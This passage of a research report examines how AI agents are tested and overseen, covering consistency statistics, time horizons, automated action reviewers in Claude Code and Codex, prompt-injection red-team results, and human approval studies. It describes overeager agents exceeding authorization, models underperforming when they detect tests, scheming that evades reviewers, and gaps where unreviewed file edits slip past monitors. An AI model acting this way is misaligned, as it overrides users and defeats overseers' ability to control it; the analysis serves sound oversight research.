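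AI developers' reports are often unclear on this point. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined documents in which developers report zero or nearly zero successes on a test. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither number is a count of independent trials, so neither can be used as n in the 3/n formula.

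Repeating a case is still useful, because it shows whether the agent does the same thing twice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. For each task they took the share of successful runs, p̂, and scored consistency as

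(2p̂ − 1)²

The measure is meant to be separate from accuracy, so an agent scores 1 whether it succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five. An agent that succeeds on four of the five scores only 0.36.

Consistency of outcomes remained low for every model. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so upgrading to a more capable model won't necessarily make an agent more consistent.

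An agent may therefore pass a test once by luck. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how consistently Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, refused harmful requests. A single run agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, and three runs agreed with it on 95%. Even five runs will usually miss a rare failure, since an agent that fails a case 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing it five times in a row. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* advises more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. Testing the refund agent requires many different complaints, each run several times.

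### Test cases like real work

The bound applies only to the kind of case the testers sampled, so 300 complaints about kitchen goods handled without a failure put no bound on how often the agent fails with jewelry. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Requests within the collections were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The collections are still useful, because they were designed to resemble attacks and the real messages came from ordinary use, but a good score on them puts no bound on failures in ordinary traffic.

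Changes in wording can affect an agent's performance more than technical changes. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out and renamed data fields, most models handled this well, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. A shop that tests its agent only on complaints its employees wrote in tidy sentences may therefore overestimate how well the agent performs. A test's answer key can also be wrong. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. On those 26, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, although the newest models had far fewer violations overall. These results are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the judging.

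Test cases are also usually shorter than real jobs. The best-known measurements of how task length affects success are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, testers run a model about eight times on each task and fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.

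The gap between the two horizons can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An agent that pays refunds unattended has to succeed far more than 80% of the time, and Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no horizons for 95% or 99%. Extrapolation doesn't help much, because the result depends heavily on the method. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while starting from the 50% figure and assuming a constant risk of failure per minute gives about 4 minutes.

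The published horizons are also rough estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving testers little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task set as nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were still becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where success depends on judgment. Deciding whether a customer is honest probably depends on judgment too.

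METR acknowledges other differences between its tasks and real work, and Witkin cites them in *Against the METR graph* as part of a broader attack on the benchmark. Software can score every task, no task involves other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. The refund agent, by contrast, works with a courier agent, and its mistakes cost money.

Figures from real work are lower and vary widely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates. In October 2026, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software that serves models to users. An average score depends on the mix of jobs, so the shop's result will be too high if its test has too many easy complaints.

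In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses company data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap comes from timing different people, because METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. These numbers are evidence that tests overstate performance on real jobs, but they don't give a rate of harmful actions, because they measure whether agents finish their work and an unfinished task may do no harm.

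### An unchanged agent

A test result applies to the specific model, prompt and tools tested. Shajari lists other parts that can change, including an agent's memory, its learned skills and the other agents it calls on. An agent that learns while it works can change without anyone updating it.

An evaluation that tracks only an average score can miss a drop in one part of an agent's performance when its work changes. In the small pilot reported in *The Digital Apprentice*, the average grade fell only slightly when requests moved to a new topic, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step fell to 0.770.

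The shop also can't combine 25 years of monthly tests into 90,000 trials if it replaces the model every few months. By Kaur's calculation, a tester comparing the old version with the new one needs about 3,700 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 300 cases per version, the shop would expect three failures from one and one or two from the other, and would learn very little about which is better.

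Changing the test creates a similar problem. When METR (2026) moved to a new task set, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Every estimate changed, although most stayed within their earlier confidence intervals. If a shop rewrites its test complaints and changes its agent in the same month, it won't know which change moved the score.

### No retrying until a pass

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 cases in a fresh set. If the shop lets it try again with a new set each time, its chance of passing within ten attempts is about 40%. Reusing the same 300 cases is worse, because the employees who fix the agent between attempts will tailor their fixes to those cases.

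A milder version happens whenever a team tries several designs and keeps the one with the best score. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, measured the effect on 80 customer-service tasks, using 40 to choose among three ways of organizing an agent and the other 40 to check the choice. With the small model Qwen3-8B, adding a planning step and a verifier raised the success rate by 3.75 percentage points on the first set but didn't change it on the second. Forty tasks are too few to rule out a real benefit, and the researchers don't claim to. But a team that had used all 80 tasks to choose the design would have had none left to check whether the gain carried over to new tasks.

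### The same behavior when tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Suppose the refund agent recognizes 80% of the test complaints, perhaps because their order numbers come from the same range, and handles those more carefully. Only 60 of the 300 cases then show its ordinary behavior, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If it recognizes all of them, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on its failure rate in real work.

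Kaur treats this as a practical concern, because models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If a model follows one policy whenever it detects a test, its answers in effect all reflect a single decision. Hundreds of them are then not hundreds of independent pieces of evidence, so adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't help. Kaur gives no figure for how often models behave this way, and evaluators can't estimate one from clean results, which look the same whether an agent is always careful or careful only during tests. Evaluators can search an agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

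### How far better testing helps

Defenders of periodic evaluation can reply that most of these problems come from bad testing. A random audit of real work solves two of them, because the audited refunds are real and the agent can't recognize a test if it can't tell which refunds the auditor will pick. But the size of the sample still limits what the audit can establish. If an auditor checks 200 of the month's 30,000 actions and finds nothing wrong, there could still be about 450 bad ones. The shop can use the auditor's time better by drawing all 200 from the 1,500 irreversible actions. If they are all fine, there could be at most about 22 failures among those 1,500.

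This assumes that the auditor recognizes every bad action they review. If the auditor misses one in five bad actions, the limit rises from 22 to about 28. Some failures, like the cracked-kettle fraud, can't be detected from any single refund.

Retesting after every change deals with updates the shop knows about. It doesn't help when a supplier alters a model without notice or when customers start behaving differently, so the shop also needs tests at regular intervals. Each new test restarts the count of clean trials, so a shop that updates its agent often may never have strong evidence about rare failures in the version it is running.

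Sequential tests allow a shop to check results as they arrive without invalidating the test. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. The shop chooses in advance a failure rate that it would accept, say 0.1%, and one that it wouldn't, say 1%. It then keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are under the bad rate to how likely they are under the good one. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean case multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10. The agent passes if the ratio falls to 0.05 and fails if it reaches 20.

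An agent with no failures passes after 332 cases. One failure adds about 254 more, and two failures in the first 170 cases end the test. An agent with a 1% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing, however often the shop checks the ratio. This limit no longer holds if someone repairs the agent partway through and continues the same count, or tests the repaired agent on cases that the repair was based on. The shop should also apply Xu and colleagues' remedy for selection and keep some cases unseen until the design is final. Kaur recommends that developers publish their pass criteria beforehand and that independent bodies hold the unseen cases.

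A more probing test can provide stronger evidence than a longer one. Kaur gives the example of an attack that gets a harmful result from nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If an unsafe model fails one in 1,000 prompts on a fixed list and an acceptable model fails one in 2,000, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a row to lower the odds as much. The rates are invented, and to find the real ones the shop would have to try its attack on an agent it had deliberately made faulty. It would also have to count a whole attack as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the reply to the one before.

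Even a shop that does all of this can't learn about a one-in-30,000 failure from a few hundred cases a month. It also can't write tests for failures that nobody has imagined, and its auditors may overlook the same problems as the people who wrote the refund policy. The shop can wait for a customer to complain if the rare failure is a $40 refund to the wrong person, but it needs a permission or a check to stop an email containing the customer list from going to a stranger.

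## Benchmark tests of automated reviewers

An automated reviewer might stop an email containing the customer list if it detects the problem before the email goes out. The two best-documented reviewers check coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model replaces most of the user's approvals. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Both companies have published how their reviewers work and how often the reviewers make mistakes.

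### Which actions get reviewed

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do actions that the user's narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including commands to the operating system, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the reviewer.

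Auto-review depends on the sandbox and leaves it unchanged. Within the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit a set folder and run local commands without asking. It has to request approval to go further, for example to use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent then answers the request in the user's place.

If the online shop copied auto mode, its refund agent could read orders and write internal notes without review, but every payment and email would go to the reviewer. If the shop copied Auto-review, payments might go to the reviewer only if they exceeded $50. The cracked-kettle claims, all under $50, would then never reach the reviewer.

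### How the reviewer decides

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the reviewer considers the same information again in the second stage, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision by claiming that the user had already approved something. It also removes tool results, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. When Anthropic tried other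 combinations, adding the explanations and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching unauthorized actions. Showing it only the agent's actions produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. This gives it more context than Anthropic's reviewer has, but also exposes it to more text that could mislead it. The two systems use different models, so comparing their results can't show which approach is better.

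Both reviewers apply written rules against serious harm, such as destroying data, leaking secrets or weakening security. According to Anthropic's current documentation, some of auto mode's rules are absolute, while others don't apply if the action is a listed exception or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite a branch's history if the user directly asks for that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". In the shop, "refund this order in full" would authorize a $480 refund, but "sort this customer out" wouldn't. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that blocks them before they reach the reviewer.

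### After a refusal

A refusal rarely ends the job. Both systems tell the agent why its action was blocked and instruct it to find a safer approach rather than bypass the block. Auto mode hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the run. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within its last 50 reviews. A Codex user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

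The reviewer can also fail to reach a decision, for example because its server times out. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then blocks the action. A shop would want the same default for payments, but it would then need somebody to deal with the customers left waiting.

### Work handed to other agents

Coding agents often pass part of a job to sub-agents. Inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task the main agent assigns looks authorized to a reviewer that relies on the user's messages. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent receives it, and can refuse the handoff. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, sub-agents also inherit auto mode, so it reviews their individual actions too.

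When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer reads the whole record of its actions, in case something the sub-agent read misled it. If the reviewer finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, but with a warning attached. Newer versions also review each message between agents before delivering it. OpenAI does not mention a separate check on delegated work in its description of Auto-review, and Anthropic has not published error rates for its handoff checks.

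These checks look for dangerous actions, so they leave out many coordination failures. In the return-label mix-up, for instance, the courier agent did nothing harmful and its report was true, so a reviewer would probably have found nothing wrong.

### False alarms

In tests from March 2026, Anthropic ran auto mode's reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
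| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real "overeager" actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. To see why Anthropic accepts that, suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. With the first stage alone, the reviewer would block about 85 acceptable actions. With both stages, it would block about four and would catch the harmful one 83% of the time. Roughly five refusals in six would still be mistakes, but auto mode returns refusals to the agent, so most of them don't interrupt a person.

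*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found another way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The seven refusals are 0.07% of all actions, or about 1% of those reviewed. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 actions include the reads and edits that skip review, so its 0.4% can't be compared with either figure.

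The OpenAI team also ran the reviewer on requests that users had approved themselves, and it accepted 99.1%. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right to approve them.

### Misses in ordinary work

Anthropic calls an action overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by using a password it happened to find. Its 52 cases of overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine.

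So small a sample leaves a wide range of possible miss rates. The usual exact method finds the lowest rate p₁ and the highest rate p₂ that are still compatible with nine misses in 52:

P(9 or more misses | p₁) = 0.025 and P(9 or fewer misses | p₂) = 0.025

This gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. In the earlier example of a shop whose agent takes 300 harmful actions between monthly tests, a reviewer with a 17% miss rate would let through 51 of them, with an interval of about 24 to 90. The shop would need its own miss rate, since coding mistakes may be easier or harder to recognize than bad refunds. The 5.7% result has a narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it covers only one kind of harm, and Anthropic generated the cases.

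The 17% calls for caution for two more reasons. The 52 cases include only overeager actions that somebody noticed, and actions nobody noticed may also be harder for a reviewer to catch. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the reviewer should see, and a design chosen on one set of cases may do worse on new ones, as Xu and colleagues found with customer-service agents.

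In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but no version it tried did more good than harm. The shop's reviewer could make the same mistake if a manager wrote "keep this customer happy" and the agent responded with a $480 refund.

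An agent can retry until a third refusal returns control to a person, which raises the chance that a harmful action gets through. If an agent attempts three harmful actions and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one succeeds about 43% of the time. Attempts at the same goal are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower.

Auto-review did better on OpenAI's own test, catching 90.3% of overeager actions and missing 9.7%. But the cases were synthetic and OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, so this miss rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%. Auto-review also scored 96.1% on a harder benchmark, which counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. A reviewer can therefore score well and still let through a harmful action that comes before the one it rejects.

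Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". They also say it does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. OpenAI recommends other kinds of monitoring for scheming, including reading the model's reasoning.

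### Ambiguous requests

Reviewers have more trouble when the user's request could cover several things and only some of them are allowed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench to test auto mode on 128 such requests across four kinds of administrative work. They varied how explicit each request was, how many things it might apply to, and whether it concerned a low-risk or a high-risk system. One request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the environment also contained similar jobs that the user hadn't authorized the agent to touch. A fixed rule determined which jobs the request covered.

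The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model checked each one against the fixed rule, and a person who reviewed 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Of the 142 unauthorized actions, auto mode allowed 115, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| Task | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked | Requests completed safely, without and with auto mode |
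|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 | 28.1% and 28.1% |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 | 21.9% and 18.8% |
| Deleting code branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 | 25.0% and 25.0% |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 | 43.8% and 59.4% |
| All | 115 of 142 | 22 of 111 | 29.7% and 32.8% |

Many of the missed actions never reached the reviewer. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and of stored files as ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting something, it edited the list instead, and auto mode allows such edits without review. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unauthorized. The agent made them because editing was the easiest tool available, not to escape review. Similarly, the refund agent might need a reviewer's approval for payments but be free to edit the spreadsheet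 they are made from.

The size of this gap depends on the simulation. In many companies, the real list of jobs is on a server, and changing it takes a command that auto mode would review. Ji and colleagues reply that some real projects keep such information in project files, for example when a company manages its servers through configuration files.

The reviewer also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It allowed 64 of 91 unauthorized actions (a 70.3% miss rate) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (a 31.9% false-alarm rate). So even if auto mode had reviewed every edit, it would probably have missed most of the unauthorized actions. Part of the reason is that Anthropic removes tool results from the reviewer's input, including the list that the agent has just read, which the reviewer may need to determine whether a job belongs to the user.

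The reviewer apparently relied on how sweeping or risky an action looked. Overall, it missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest, although differences between the tasks explain some of this gap. It missed 74.7% of unauthorized actions on high-risk systems, compared with 88.1% on low-risk ones, but its false-alarm rate was also higher on high-risk systems (34.8% against 9.2%). In the shop, such a reviewer would question many legitimate large refunds and still approve most of the wrong ones.

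Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests sample different work. Anthropic collected cases in which agents happened to overstep during ordinary jobs. AmPermBench is designed to place permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so nearly every request tests the reviewer at its weakest point. Neither rate predicts the other. A shop might see something closer to the lower rate if its managers give precise instructions, but it should worry about the higher one if they write vague instructions such as "deal with the kettle complaints".

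Auto mode made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent safely completed 42 requests (32.8%) with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) without any reviewer. The researchers ran each request only once in each condition, so a difference of four could easily be chance. The gain came entirely from restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19. Ji and colleagues credit the reviewer with blocking unauthorized restarts, but by their counts it blocked only one unauthorized action on that task. Most of that improvement must have another cause, such as the agent behaving differently in the second set of runs.

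These results describe auto mode as it was in April 2026, when its reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it also receives more information, such as whether code is going to a public or a private location and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic's tests of the newer version, published in August, didn't include AmPermBench, and none of the improvements Anthropic lists concerns edits to project files. How well the current reviewer handles ambiguous requests is therefore unknown.

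### Deliberate attacks

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in synthetic tests of prompt injection, Auto-review caught 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The figure falls to 90.2% when it includes deletions and tampering with data. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because the harm wasn't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

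Anthropic hired the AI safety company Apollo Research to attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

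The 7% miss rate makes the new version look slightly better than it is, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making its changes. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one missed nearly 8% of them (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the 88% that the old version caught). That is still a clear improvement, and its carrying over to unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch individual cases. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms increased. It warns that the attacks were built to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't a miss rate for normal use.

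Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products in July 2026 for Anthropic, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios and running each ten times:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% for each of three models |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The absence of successful attacks with auto mode on is very little evidence of its effect, because Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without it. The ten runs of each scenario also aren't independent, so the result may be little stronger than 72 trials with no successful attack, which would be compatible with a success rate of up to 4% on attacks of this type. The Codex result is better evidence of what a reviewer can add. With Auto-review on, successful attacks fell by about 70%, though one in 17 attacks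 still worked.

Anthropic paid for the comparison and published it shortly after OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review. The testers used their own browser connection instead of either company's, so they didn't test the protections built into the companies' connections. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation of its resistance to prompt injection. Outside researchers have gotten harmful actions past both companies' reviewers.

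### Several layers of reviewers

If one reviewer misses too much, a company could add more. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tried this in healthcare, with layers of AI reviewers modeled on a hospital's nurses, physicians and specialists. The layers determine how closely the reviewers examine a case, not what an agent is permitted to do.

One model decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns the chosen reviewers to three tiers. Each reviewer returns a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether to escalate the case. One yes starts an escalation, but the next tier can reject it and send the case back with comments. A final model reads all the opinions and makes the assessment. The system can also refer a case to a human clinician. It often did so when its reviewers were highly confident, because they had judged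 the risk to be high or critical.

The system beat the strongest alternatives on four of five medical safety benchmarks, usually by a small margin. With the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on a test of ethical choices in triage (deciding which patients to treat first), against 57.1% for the next-best method. On multiple-choice questions about health, it scored 92.0% against 91.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Removing the lowest tier, which makes the first check, reduced performance most, and placing the strongest models in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This supports spending money on the first check, since a case it wrongly passes may never reach the other tiers.

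These benchmarks test whether a system gives safe answers to medical questions and prompts. They don't measure how often it would block a harmful action by an agent, so they provide no miss rate to compare with those of auto mode and Auto-review. The reviewers were general-purpose models playing medical roles, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers built on the same model may make the same mistakes. In one comparison, a single model playing all the roles did only slightly worse than the full system. Safety declined as the researchers replaced more reviewers with ones instructed to play down risks.

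In a separate study, doctors gave the system feedback on triage cases, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. The doctors caught errors that three tiers of automated review had missed.

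## People compared with automated reviewers

Those doctors were experts commenting on individual cases. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually trying to get something else done and sees one prompt after another. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared such people with auto mode's reviewer on the same commands, and the people did very badly.

### One dangerous command per session

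Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode's reviewer.

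The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). In 800 cases the reviewer blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases it was the other way round. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

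A company that used both and stopped a command if either objected would catch 943 commands (89.6%), 0.6 percentage points more than with the reviewer alone, but someone would still have to answer every prompt. If the person could overrule the reviewer, the result could be far worse, because the company would stop a command only when both objected, which happened 137 times (13.0%). That figure assumes people would approve a blocked command as readily as an ordinary one, though most would probably check more carefully after the software had refused it.

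The testers and the reviewer also tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, but they blocked only 6. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, so the commands that got past the reviewer were probably harder for people to recognize too. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would therefore underestimate how much gets past both, getting 9.5% when the actual figure was 10.4%.

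Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and some of the decline may have another cause. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the command at random.

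Fatigue also explains only a small part of the gap between people and the reviewer. If all the testers had done as well as the early ones, they would have blocked about 179 commands, far short of 937, so shorter sessions or more breaks would not have closed the gap.

### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result while making auto mode the default. It also decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and those are likely the ones its reviewer is instructed to block. Auto mode missed most of the unauthorized actions on AmPermBench, where the danger was that the agent would affect somebody else's job or file. A person who knows which jobs are hers might do better than the reviewer in such cases, but Anthropic's experiment didn't include any.

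The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have read commands less carefully than a programmer who could lose a week of work. But they also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

The experiment measures the average catch rate well (the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%), but it can't show how much individuals differ because each tester saw only one planted command. The average could mean that one tester in seven reads everything and would catch nearly every dangerous command, or that all of them read about one prompt in seven. Only in the first case could a company find its careful reviewers and rely on them. The experiment also had no group of careful experts, and no group that had only a few important actions to judge.

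Anthropic also doesn't report how often people or the reviewer raised false alarms in the experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate on employees' ordinary work makes it unlikely that the reviewer scored well by blocking too much, but a full comparison needs the rates of both misses and false alarms from the same sessions.

### Independent experiments

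People did better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

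| Arrangement | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model passes some actions to the person | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Person's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The first group's rate of 59.6% is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 prompts, and they described each action in plain language, which may have helped. But the actions were so different that the two rates can't be compared directly.

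Chance could easily produce the difference between the first two groups. In the second group, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, along with three of the eleven actions that the tasks required, so that group's result doesn't show that the model was a poor reviewer. People then approved 46% of the unrequested actions it passed to them. If the model had refused everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions but also blocked the three required ones.

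Whether those approvals were mistakes is debatable. In the first group, 88% of people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts this as a failure because nobody had asked for the call, but a user who reads the request and agrees has arguably authorized it. The same argument applies to approving $12 of travel insurance, but it is weaker for approving a command that destroys a database.

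The third group, whose members wrote their own rules, is a rare test of graded permissions. After adjustment, Yan found that it blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve every action (95% interval 8 to 32). People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had settled very little in advance. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. The volunteers were also writing rules for an imaginary day, unlike a finance director who sets a $500 cap for a refund agent, so the result is mainly evidence against asking ordinary users to write their own tiers.

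*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review an agent's finished work, which is a different job from approving its actions. The 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 faults (39%; one result was missing). In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking a clerk whether she is sure about a refund would therefore be a poor way to find her mistakes.

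Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the fault.

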